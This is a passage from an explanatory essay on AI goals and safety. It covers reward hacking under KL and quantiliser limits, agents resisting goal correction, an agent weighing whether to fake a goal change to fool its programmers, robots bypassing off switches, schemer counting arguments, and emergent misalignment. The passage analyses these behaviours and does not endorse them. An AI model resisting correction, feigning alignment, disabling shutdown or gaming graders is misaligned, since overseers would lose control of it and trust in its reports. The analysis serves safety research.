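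The paper proves the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. Loosening the penalty then lets true quality rise without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. The paper finds the same contrast for a satisficer that picks at random from the answers above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the satisficer's answers end up no better than the default if errors are heavy-tailed, but improve indefinitely if errors are sufficiently light-tailed.

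Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to be related to quality, a case their positive theorem doesn't cover. Later reward models could also have heavier tails.

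A stricter measure of distance can close this gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a very rare answer common much more heavily. The last column of the table shows that the exploit requires a larger Rényi divergence of order 2 as the error grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward bounded for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments, it also kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did. Designers can also avoid the problem by capping the reward for each answer. A cap on the average reward isn't enough, because an agent could reach it with a few extreme exploits.

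None of this helps if the default is unsafe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider an agent that has to stay close to a model that predicts what trusted people would do. Even if those people would never do a certain terrible thing, the model can't rule it out in a situation unlike any in its training data. It therefore gives some probability to any behavior that a short computer program can describe, including "maximise the reward from now on". If describing that behavior and the new situation takes about 1,000 extra bits, the agent can switch to it and diverge from the model by a total of roughly 1,000 bits over its whole life.

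More training data hardly helps, because simple but unprecedented events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found. Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run. When they trained a real language model with a KL penalty, its behavior was bad but not catastrophic, and consistent with most of their argument. They propose instead a model that asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted people would do, which they sum up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". No practical version of this model exists to test.

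### The temptation to loosen the limit

Even a limit that works can reduce performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that an agent tied closely to a mediocre default will stay mediocre, while one tied more loosely can exploit the proxy. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward exploitation, but its own method did better without one. Developers who get results like these will want to drop the penalty, which may be reasonable for an image generator.

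The visible score is a poor guide to when a limit has become too loose. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put agents into small text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Training directly on the reward reliably increased the reward, but failed to improve safety and sometimes made safety worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) adds that a KL limit can keep exploits rare if they are already rare in the default policy, but doesn't guarantee that training will make them rarer.

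Fixing the reward and limiting optimisation are most effective together, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and a reshaped reward with diminishing returns fails if optimisation is too aggressive. Marklund and colleagues also want ways to reduce the risk without giving up capability, and suggest that designers keep updating the objective while the agent works.

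Until such methods exist, a company that tightens its limits may lose customers to one that doesn't. A company using a quantiliser could loosen its limits by changing a single number. Lowering *q* from 0.01 to 0.001 would improve results as measured by the proxy, but it would also raise the maximum chance of disaster in the factory example from 1 to 10 per cent.

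## Does a stable goal make the danger smaller or larger?

A company that finds its agent poisoning a stream, or realizes that it set a limit too loosely, will want to correct the agent, but it may not be able to if the agent keeps its present goal. Stability also has advantages. Bostrom pointed out that if designers can make an agent stably pursue a goal they chose, other people can predict something about its behavior before anyone builds it. A stable goal also doesn't drift, so no one can talk the book-loving agent into burning books.

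A stable goal can be safer than one that drifts but more dangerous than one people can correct. Suppose developers build many agents and give 10 per cent of them a harmful goal by mistake. If each good goal has a 1 per cent chance of turning harmful every year, and harmful ones never recover, about 46 per cent of the agents will have a harmful goal after 50 years. If all the goals are stable, the figure stays at 10 per cent. If people can find and correct the mistakes, the figure could fall close to zero.

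### Why an agent would protect its goal

Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its goal. The agent compares possible futures by its present goal. If that goal changes, its future self will work towards something else, and the present goal will probably be achieved less fully.

The paperclip factory is a numerical example of the argument. The agent expects 180 paperclips from rebuilding the machine, which will poison the stream. Its engineers now want to add the deduction of 150 that they forgot. With the deduction, the agent would leave the machine alone and make 100 paperclips. The present goal counts only paperclips, so by that measure the correction is a loss of 80. The agent may understand why the engineers want the change, but its goal gives no weight to their reason.

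The same reasoning would lead an agent to protect a good goal. An agent that already valued clean water would resist a polluter who tried to remove that value. An agent would also resist harmless additions to its goal. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot from Omohundro's talk would resist learning to enjoy checkers, because it would then play less chess.

For software, Bostrom considers goal preservation even more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another copy has the same goal. If someone changes the goal in every copy, no program pursues the original goal, even though all of them are still running. Gallow's agent with random desires is also somewhat more likely to keep its desires than to change them, and Gallow accepts that such an agent might refuse a shutdown meant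 to alter them. He doesn't infer that it would try to eliminate humanity, because people might help it get what it wants as well as threaten it.

### When a change serves the present goal

Bostrom also described situations in which an agent would change its final goal on purpose. An agent that wants others to trust its promises might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let them inspect the result. Another agent might change its goal to please or frustrate others who care what its goals are, or because it has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. An agent might also delete a part of its goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and is very unlikely to matter.

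Deleting part of a goal could be dangerous. Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone, and it foresees almost no chance that killing would yield more paperclips. It could delete the prohibition to save memory and behave as before until a situation arose in which killing would yield more paperclips.

Gallow has a neater case. An agent has two buttons, and its only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as many times as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. With nine presses, starting on the left, the agent will alternate and press the left button five times. Letting its goal change is the best way to achieve the original goal, because an agent determined to keep that goal would never press the left button at all.

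Real cases are more likely to involve other agents. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its current one. The agent may need to actually change its goal, rather than just behave as if it had, when others can see the goal itself. In the paper's example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless your utility function changes.

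Suppose a paperclip agent expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it stays on. Its programmers will switch it off unless it gives their welfare as much weight as paperclips, which would halve its output. By its present goal, its options are worth:

- Refuse: 0
- Change the goal: 500
- Pretend to change it: chance of fooling the programmers × 1,000

The agent will change its goal if its chance of fooling people is below 50 per cent, and will only pretend to change it if the chance is higher. In the paper's opening story, an agent considers pretending but decides it would probably get caught, so it really changes its goal. It still has its new concern for people when it later becomes powerful enough to ignore them.

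People may be able to bargain for a better goal, but only while they can threaten the agent and check what it has done. Miller and colleagues expect no such pressure on an agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment. By contrast, they expect that among many evenly matched AIs, each would trade away nearly all of its original goal for whatever helps it survive. That wouldn't necessarily favour humans, because a changed goal suits whoever had the power to demand it or the money to pay for it. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests, for example, that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. Miller and colleagues write that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about AI risk.

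### The timing problem

An agent can have a reason to keep its goal and still not be irrational if it gives the goal up. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Bostrom's thesis has to rely on means-rationality because it is supposed to hold for agents with almost any end.

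In one of their examples, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and never finishes the wall. She worked toward the goal on the first day, and by the second day, when she did no painting, she no longer had it. So she never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time.

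Critics reply that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows it won't be blue unless she keeps wanting it, so pressing the button is a necessary means to her goal. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally has to secure the means it will need later, but make an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself. If Marian gives up the goal, she will have stopped caring about the wall by the time it is left unfinished, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

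The exception is hard to defend, because a person can be irrational about means without failing as a result. Someone who needs to catch an early train and doesn't bother to set an alarm makes a mistake at bedtime, even if the railway later cancels the train. Marian's mistake likewise doesn't depend on what she wants the next day.

The disagreement is partly about what it is to have a goal. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for two days. Alternatively, it can make 10 paperclips today, switch overnight to wanting cakes, and make 10 cakes tomorrow. Its choice depends on how it scores the two days:

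| What the agent counts | Keep the goal | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on both days | 20 | 10 |
| Paperclips today only | 10 | 10 |
| Each day, whatever it wants on that day | 20 | 20 |

Suppose an agent's goal is to make paperclips today but will be switched to something else tomorrow. The agent has a reason to resist the switch only if it counts paperclips on both days. If it ignores tomorrow, it has no reason to resist, but it would also be too short-sighted to plan a takeover. If it scores each day by that day's goal, it would willingly switch, and it would score even higher by adopting a goal so easy that it could hardly fail.

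Southan answers that he is claiming only that an agent that gives up its goal has not broken a rule of instrumental rationality. He is not making a claim about any particular utility function or predicting what an agent will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent may well keep its goal. He also allows that AIs might preserve their goals for other reasons, such as resembling people, but says these reasons wouldn't apply to every possible superintelligence, as Bostrom's thesis is meant to.

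This answer makes the paper's conclusion easier to accept but less reassuring. The expected-utility maximiser in the standard argument scores all future outcomes by its present utility function, so it counts paperclips on both days and will usually resist a change to its goal, whether or not giving in would be irrational. But if Southan and colleagues are right, we can't infer that an agent will resist merely because it is intelligent and has a goal. We would also need to know how it evaluates a future in which it wants something else, which for present AI systems depends on training.

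### An agent that is unsure what people want

A designer could also try to give the agent a goal that makes correction useful to it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can take a proposed action without asking, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

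Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12 to the human. Being off is worth 0. If the human knows which value is correct, the options are worth:

- Act without asking: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot waits because the human will stop the action only if it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is worth +10 does slightly better by waiting, with an expected value of 9.9 compared with 9.78 for acting at once.

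This works only if the robot treats the human's decision as information. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (−1), or −0.5, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Soares and others had earlier tried to make an agent accept shutdown by adjusting its utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The uncertain robot instead prefers to leave the decision to the human.

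### When the human makes mistakes

The result changes if the robot is certain and the human is unreliable. Suppose the robot is sure the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops a good action one time in ten. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while acting is worth 10, so the robot bypasses the switch.

People would sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think the car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong would deny an adult engineer the off switch too.

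How much doubt is enough depends on the human's reliability. Suppose the human also allows a harmful action one time in ten, and the robot gives +10 a probability of *q* and −12 the rest:

- Act: 10*q* − 12(1 − *q*)
- Wait: 0.9 × 10*q* − 0.1 × 12(1 − *q*)

Waiting is best when *q* is between about 12 and 92 per cent. The robot switches itself off below that range and acts without asking above it.

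The paper also gives a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to wait = variance of the robot's beliefs × average responsiveness of the human − size of the action's expected value × probability that the human overrules the robot

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its value rises slightly. The part after the minus sign is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. More doubt makes waiting more attractive, as long as the human's choices reflect what is good for them.

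The original paper's simple model of human error assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. But people can also make mistakes when the stakes are high, particularly if the agent's plan is too complicated to follow. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

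Making a robot doubt everything doesn't solve this problem. In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of available actions. A company that wanted a more useful product would therefore have a reason to remove the extra doubt.

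### Doubt that runs out

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this as an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, get the information it needs, and then decide for itself. If the human errs one time in ten and the action's value is equally likely to be +10 or −12, waiting is worth 3.9 on average. If the robot could find out the true value on its own, it could act at +10 and stop at −12, which is worth 5 on average.

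If the robot learns the true value, this is better for the human too. People most need the off switch when the robot has learned the wrong thing and is confident about it. Suppose a factory robot is unsure how much its owner values speed, quality and low costs, but never considers that the owner might care about the stream. Every goal it considers possible favours rebuilding the machine, so when the owner reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that the owner is making a mistake. The theorem doesn't cover this robot, because it applies only when the robot believes the action might be harmful.

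In the game, the human also knows how good or bad the action is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) concerns players who see only part of the situation. Suppose the robot has read a safety report that the human hasn't seen, and knows that an alarming repair is harmless. Without the report, even a perfectly sensible human would stop the repair, so the robot has a reason not to ask. It could show the human the report, but sharing the evidence is harder when it consists of a million lines of code.

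Uncertainty about what people want is also different from an unstable goal. The robot's final goal is always to do what is best for the human, even as its beliefs about what that involves change. It would have the usual reason to resist anyone who tried to replace that goal, including a designer who later realised that the goal served the wrong person or ignored everyone else. Designers still have to specify this more general goal correctly.

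### Learning the objective during use

A fixed objective can't take account of what people learn after they write it. Marklund and colleagues' theorems assume a proxy reward that never changes, but they think an agent should be able to do better if it keeps updating the proxy. The designer could respond to what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants.

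Specifying the goal later could take far less information. In the simplified case with 1,000 possible environments, the designer needed about 10,000 bits to name a good outcome for each one in advance. A designer who could wait until the agent had discovered its environment would need to name only one outcome, which takes about 10 bits. Similarly, the coding agent on the electricity grid wouldn't need a complete list of forbidden tricks, because it could ask engineers whether they wanted a safety limit loosened before it acted.

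Asking engineers helps only if the agent realises there is something to ask about. An agent that thinks a looser limit is obviously fine won't raise it, while one that asks about everything will ask more questions than its engineers can answer. Even an agent that makes 10,000 changes a day and asks about only 1 per cent of them gives its engineers 100 questions a day to answer carefully. Feedback on what the agent has already done is easier to give, but it comes too late if a mistake has already caused a national blackout.

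The danger also depends on how the update enters the agent's goal. If the designer overwrites the proxy, an agent that plans ahead by its current proxy has the same reason to prevent the update as the factory agent had to protect its 80 paperclips. An agent that treats feedback as evidence about what people want has a reason to seek it out and no reason to falsify it, since false evidence would only mislead the agent. But if the agent's goal is to receive good feedback, it could do well by changing the people who give the feedback. Russell's social-media algorithm similarly improved its score by making its users more predictable.

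Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would avert a catastrophe. At a minimum, the agent would have to avoid irreversible actions until people had told it enough to judge them, and it would have to do so when it knew least about what they wanted.

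## Do AI systems have stable, coherent goals, and which goals does training give them?

The pi calculator has a single goal because its designers gave it one. Nobody writes a goal into a language model, so we have to find out whether training gives it one, and which. Some theorists have argued, without examining any real system, that an agent capable enough to be dangerous must have coherent goals.

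### Paying to go round in circles

Omohundro's traveller wasted fuel driving between three cities because its preferences were circular. Someone else can also profit from such preferences. Suppose an agent starts with a bar of zinc. It prefers tin to zinc, copper to tin, and zinc to copper, and will pay £1 to swap any metal for one it prefers.

1. It pays £1 to swap the zinc for tin.
2. It pays £1 to swap the tin for copper.
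3. It pays £1 to swap the copper for zinc.

The agent has its zinc back and is £3 poorer. After 100 rounds it has lost £300. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to the coherence argument, a capable agent would not let itself be exploited this way, and it can avoid all such schemes only by maximising expected utility. If that is right, we should expect any sufficiently advanced AI to act like the agents in the standard argument, whoever builds it.

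But an agent can avoid going round in circles without maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that an agent's choices fit an expected-utility calculation if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
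- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, but not when that risk is large enough.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this theorem doesn't mention exploitation. None of the theorems cited in the debate shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse by its own standards. Some concern only an agent's beliefs. Another compares strategies, but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

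Thornley thinks completeness is the condition an advanced agent could most easily do without. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A trader could try to exploit this gap by offering you the album for your egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. You have no preference against either swap, but if you accept both, you lose a dollar.

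Thornley's solution is never to choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. If you have given up the egg, you keep the album. Given some assumptions, including that you know which trades are coming, this policy blocks every money pump that exploits gaps in your preferences, and it never makes you act against a preference. It doesn't give the same protection to agents with cyclic preferences, such as the metal trader. After swapping zinc for tin and tin for copper, the trader would have to refuse zinc, which it prefers to copper, because it has already turned down tin, which it prefers to zinc.

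Gaps in an agent's preferences could matter for safety, because an agent with no preference between staying on and being off might not give up even one paperclip to prevent a shutdown.

The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the coherence argument. Harris's *Summary* of his paper explains that the argument would let us predict an AI's behavior only if AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Bales finds that nobody has a money pump (a series of trades that guarantees a loss) for agents that violate continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, a 0.1 per cent risk, or any other risk, however small. That may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a lower risk for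 its penny.

The claim about prediction is also doubtful, because we can always invent a utility function to fit what an agent does. Even the metal trader maximises utility if we say it enjoys swapping metals. Bales suggests that the goals an advanced AI is likely to develop, if any, may sometimes matter more than which formal model fits it.

These objections defeat the claim that capable agents must be coherent, but not the weaker claim that they will tend to be. A company that wants an agent to run its purchasing department, for example, will train it not to waste money on pointless swaps. Grace (2021) defends a version of the weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. We need measurements to tell how far such a force has pushed real systems toward coherence.

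### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and looked for utilities that would explain the choices.

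Larger models had more consistent preferences. For the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choices, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

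Some of these preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly. More reassuringly, larger models generally gave lower rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

The preferences were also fairly stable. They changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long software logs. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal preservation, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that the models resist such changes. Training could change the preferences. When the researchers trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with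 the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

Some models always pick "A", or always "B", when they have no clear favourite. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options and count this as indifference, which makes the utilities fit better. But a model with one of Thornley's gaps might answer the same way, and this method would not distinguish the two. To do that, researchers would have to make one option slightly better and see whether the model then reliably chose it.

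*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few cycles in models' preferences, with transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. However, many of the models chose the option in one position more often when the two options were identical.

### One ranking or several?

A model could pass these tests without having a single set of preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used a stricter test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent. If it has one ranking and random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that does so only 60 per cent of the time fails, even though its preferences don't form a cycle.

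Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four tasks, and nearly every combination of model and task failed. In one task, the models had to decide which of two people a runaway car should kill. OpenAI's small open model chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured killing the old woman rather than the athlete.

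Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent, and use a different one from one answer to the next. Suppose a model is equally likely to use any of these:

- copper, then tin, then zinc
- tin, then zinc, then copper
- zinc, then copper, then tin

Suppose a model uses each of three rankings of metals equally often: copper over tin over zinc, tin over zinc over copper, and zinc over copper over tin. It will prefer copper to tin two times out of three, tin to zinc two times out of three, and zinc to copper two times out of three. Each ranking is coherent, but the model's overall preferences are circular.

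In the runaway-car task, the best fit for one DeepSeek model used the equivalent of about five rankings, compared with 2.6 for human respondents and one for Gemma 4 31B. The extra rankings don't always represent competing values, since patchy knowledge could produce the same pattern. For example, it also took about five rankings to explain a small OLMo model's answers about which American city has more people, a question with a right answer.

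### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer, as the pi calculator would for more digits. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models and used them to predict other choices, with 94 per cent accuracy. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

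| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51% |
| Plea to try hard against no plea | 77% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 41% |

The models could clearly vary the quality of their essays, since they wrote better when someone urged them to and worse when winning would fund something harmful. But their own preferences made no detectable difference. This is good evidence against treating a model's ranking of outcomes as a set of goals it works towards. It's weaker evidence about choices between actions, because a model might put the same effort into every essay and still choose which painting to save based on its preferences.

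### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Another approach is to look at how models fail. A system with a clear but wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate this kind of failure from random failure with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

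The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that was random. Long attempts were also more erratic than short attempts at the same question, though about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

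The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made less erratic errors on easy questions and somewhat more erratic ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable goal.

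That conclusion goes too far. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence measures the share of error due to variance, not the amount of error. Suppose a larger model cuts bias² from 50 to 0.1 and variance from 50 to 1. Its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 91 per cent, although it makes hardly any errors. Such a model could carry out a long plan very well. RobertM also notes that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. A co-author of the paper replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with conclusions other than the paper's.

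*Utility Engineering* finds that larger models are more coherent, while *The Hot Mess of AI* finds that they sometimes aren't. Both findings can be true because the papers measure different things. In the first paper, Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and averaged them, which removes much of the randomness that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure in the second. If a model picks A over B in 70 per cent of attempts, its average preference is clear, but three users in ten will see it pick B. A model could have consistent preferences about short descriptions of the world and still make erratic mistakes in a long task, as a person with settled tastes can make careless ones.

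The two papers conflict only in their broader conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models have genuine internal utilities, while Hägele and colleagues doubt that complex failures will reflect any stable goal. Neither paper's experiments are enough to establish its conclusion for much more capable agents.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where the training objective was, in their view, close to what people intended. They worry that when the objective is wrong, the errors it causes would make up most of the total as models become more capable and other errors shrink. The factory agent, which poisons the stream every time, makes this kind of error.

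### Counting the possible goals

If training does produce agents with coherent goals, some people expect those goals to be bad because most possible goals are. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this reasoning: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In the case of AI, the argument is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so we should expect training to produce one of the others unless we have a good reason to think it favours the compatible ones. This is a much stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that bad goals are possible.

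*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a counting argument that Carlsmith used in a report on "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can seek power later. Carlsmith's argument is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still score well, while an honest system needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest systems, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

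Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of the counting argument. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. A network that gets those 992 right could give any answers to the rest. The number of possible sets of answers has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these sets are wrong on nearly every problem outside the 992. The counting argument would therefore predict that the network would memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but it learned to add.

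Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such networks, even though they lie close to networks that do well on new examples.

According to Belrose and Pope, both arguments treat every possibility as equally likely without a good reason. The result then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "disaster" and "no disaster", anything has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

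We can't learn much about the chance of a safe goal by counting the goals that would produce good behaviour in training, unless we also know how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose there are 1,000 such goals and only one is safe. If all are equally likely, the chance of a safe goal is 0.1 per cent. If training favours the safe goal over each of the others by 100 to 1, the chance rises to 100/1,099, or about 9 per cent. At 10,000 to 1, it is about 91 per cent.

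Defenders of counting have two good replies. First, networks generalize well partly because researchers spent decades finding methods that make them do so. Nobody has put comparable work into methods that reliably produce safe goals, or had as many chances to see them fail. Second, the network's new addition problems were much like those in its training. An AI that could seize power for the first time would be in a situation that training had never included, and its good behavior in training may not show which of several goals it would then pursue. Belrose and Pope call it an open question which patterns of behavior dominate in unfamiliar situations.

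They also doubt that a trained system has a goal in the sense the argument needs. They think it learns many habits suited to different situations, which people summarise with the word "goal". They imagine a hospital planner that generates possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that a planner with enough plans to choose from would find an odd one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital. This is a fair point against assuming that every flawed objective leads to a bid for power, though patients would still go without surgery under such a plan.

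### What narrow training can change

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mistake in training can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the task being trained. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

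The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. Without that explanation, the model seems to have learned something more general than how to write bad code, perhaps what sort of assistant would secretly give it to someone.

This fits poorly with the idea that training gives a model with no goals a single goal out of many possible ones. A model's values appear to be linked, so changing one can change others. That makes small errors in training more dangerous, but it could also help developers, because the effects of training on good examples might spread in the same way. The trained model also behaved inconsistently and gave acceptable answers most of the time. Its training had made it worse in many ways without giving it one clear, stable goal like a paperclip maximiser's.

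### Understanding the instruction

Language models have an advantage over the machines in older stories because they have learned what people usually mean. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give people tumours. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* contrasts this with simpler systems. An agent that had to minimise the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

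The key-collecting agent was correctly rewarded for opening chests during training, but it learned to pursue keys instead because collecting keys and opening chests had always occurred together. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations. GPT-4o could easily explain why hoarding keys would be pointless.

This kind of understanding prevents one type of disaster, in which a machine whose goal is to help takes its instructions too literally. It helps less if the machine has learned a different goal. The bucket agent covered its eyes because its reward depended on what it saw, not because it misunderstood tomatoes. Even if it could have explained why tomatoes need water, its reward would still have favoured the bucket.

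Zhou and Ackerman found that the preferences models consistently stated had no detectable effect on how well they worked, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring motives from what models write. This lack of effect could be reassuring when the stated preferences are bad, but is less so when they are good.

Much therefore depends on what training rewards. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, and in 10 of them a useless answer would fool the grader while an honest one would fail. A model that always tries to help would get 990 points, while one that always tries to score well would get all 1,000. The second model also has to understand what people want, to know which useless answers will look right. The gap is only 1 per cent, but training pushes towards the second model whenever their answers differ. A better grader would reduce this pressure, as long as it kept improving along with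 the model.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, warned in the essay *What failure looks like* (2019) that training works best on goals people can measure, which can differ from what people care about. For example, a system could reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any crime. This problem can arise whenever graders make mistakes and models learn to exploit them, even if most possible goals aren't bad and training doesn't pick one at random.

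## What have AI systems done when given a clear task?

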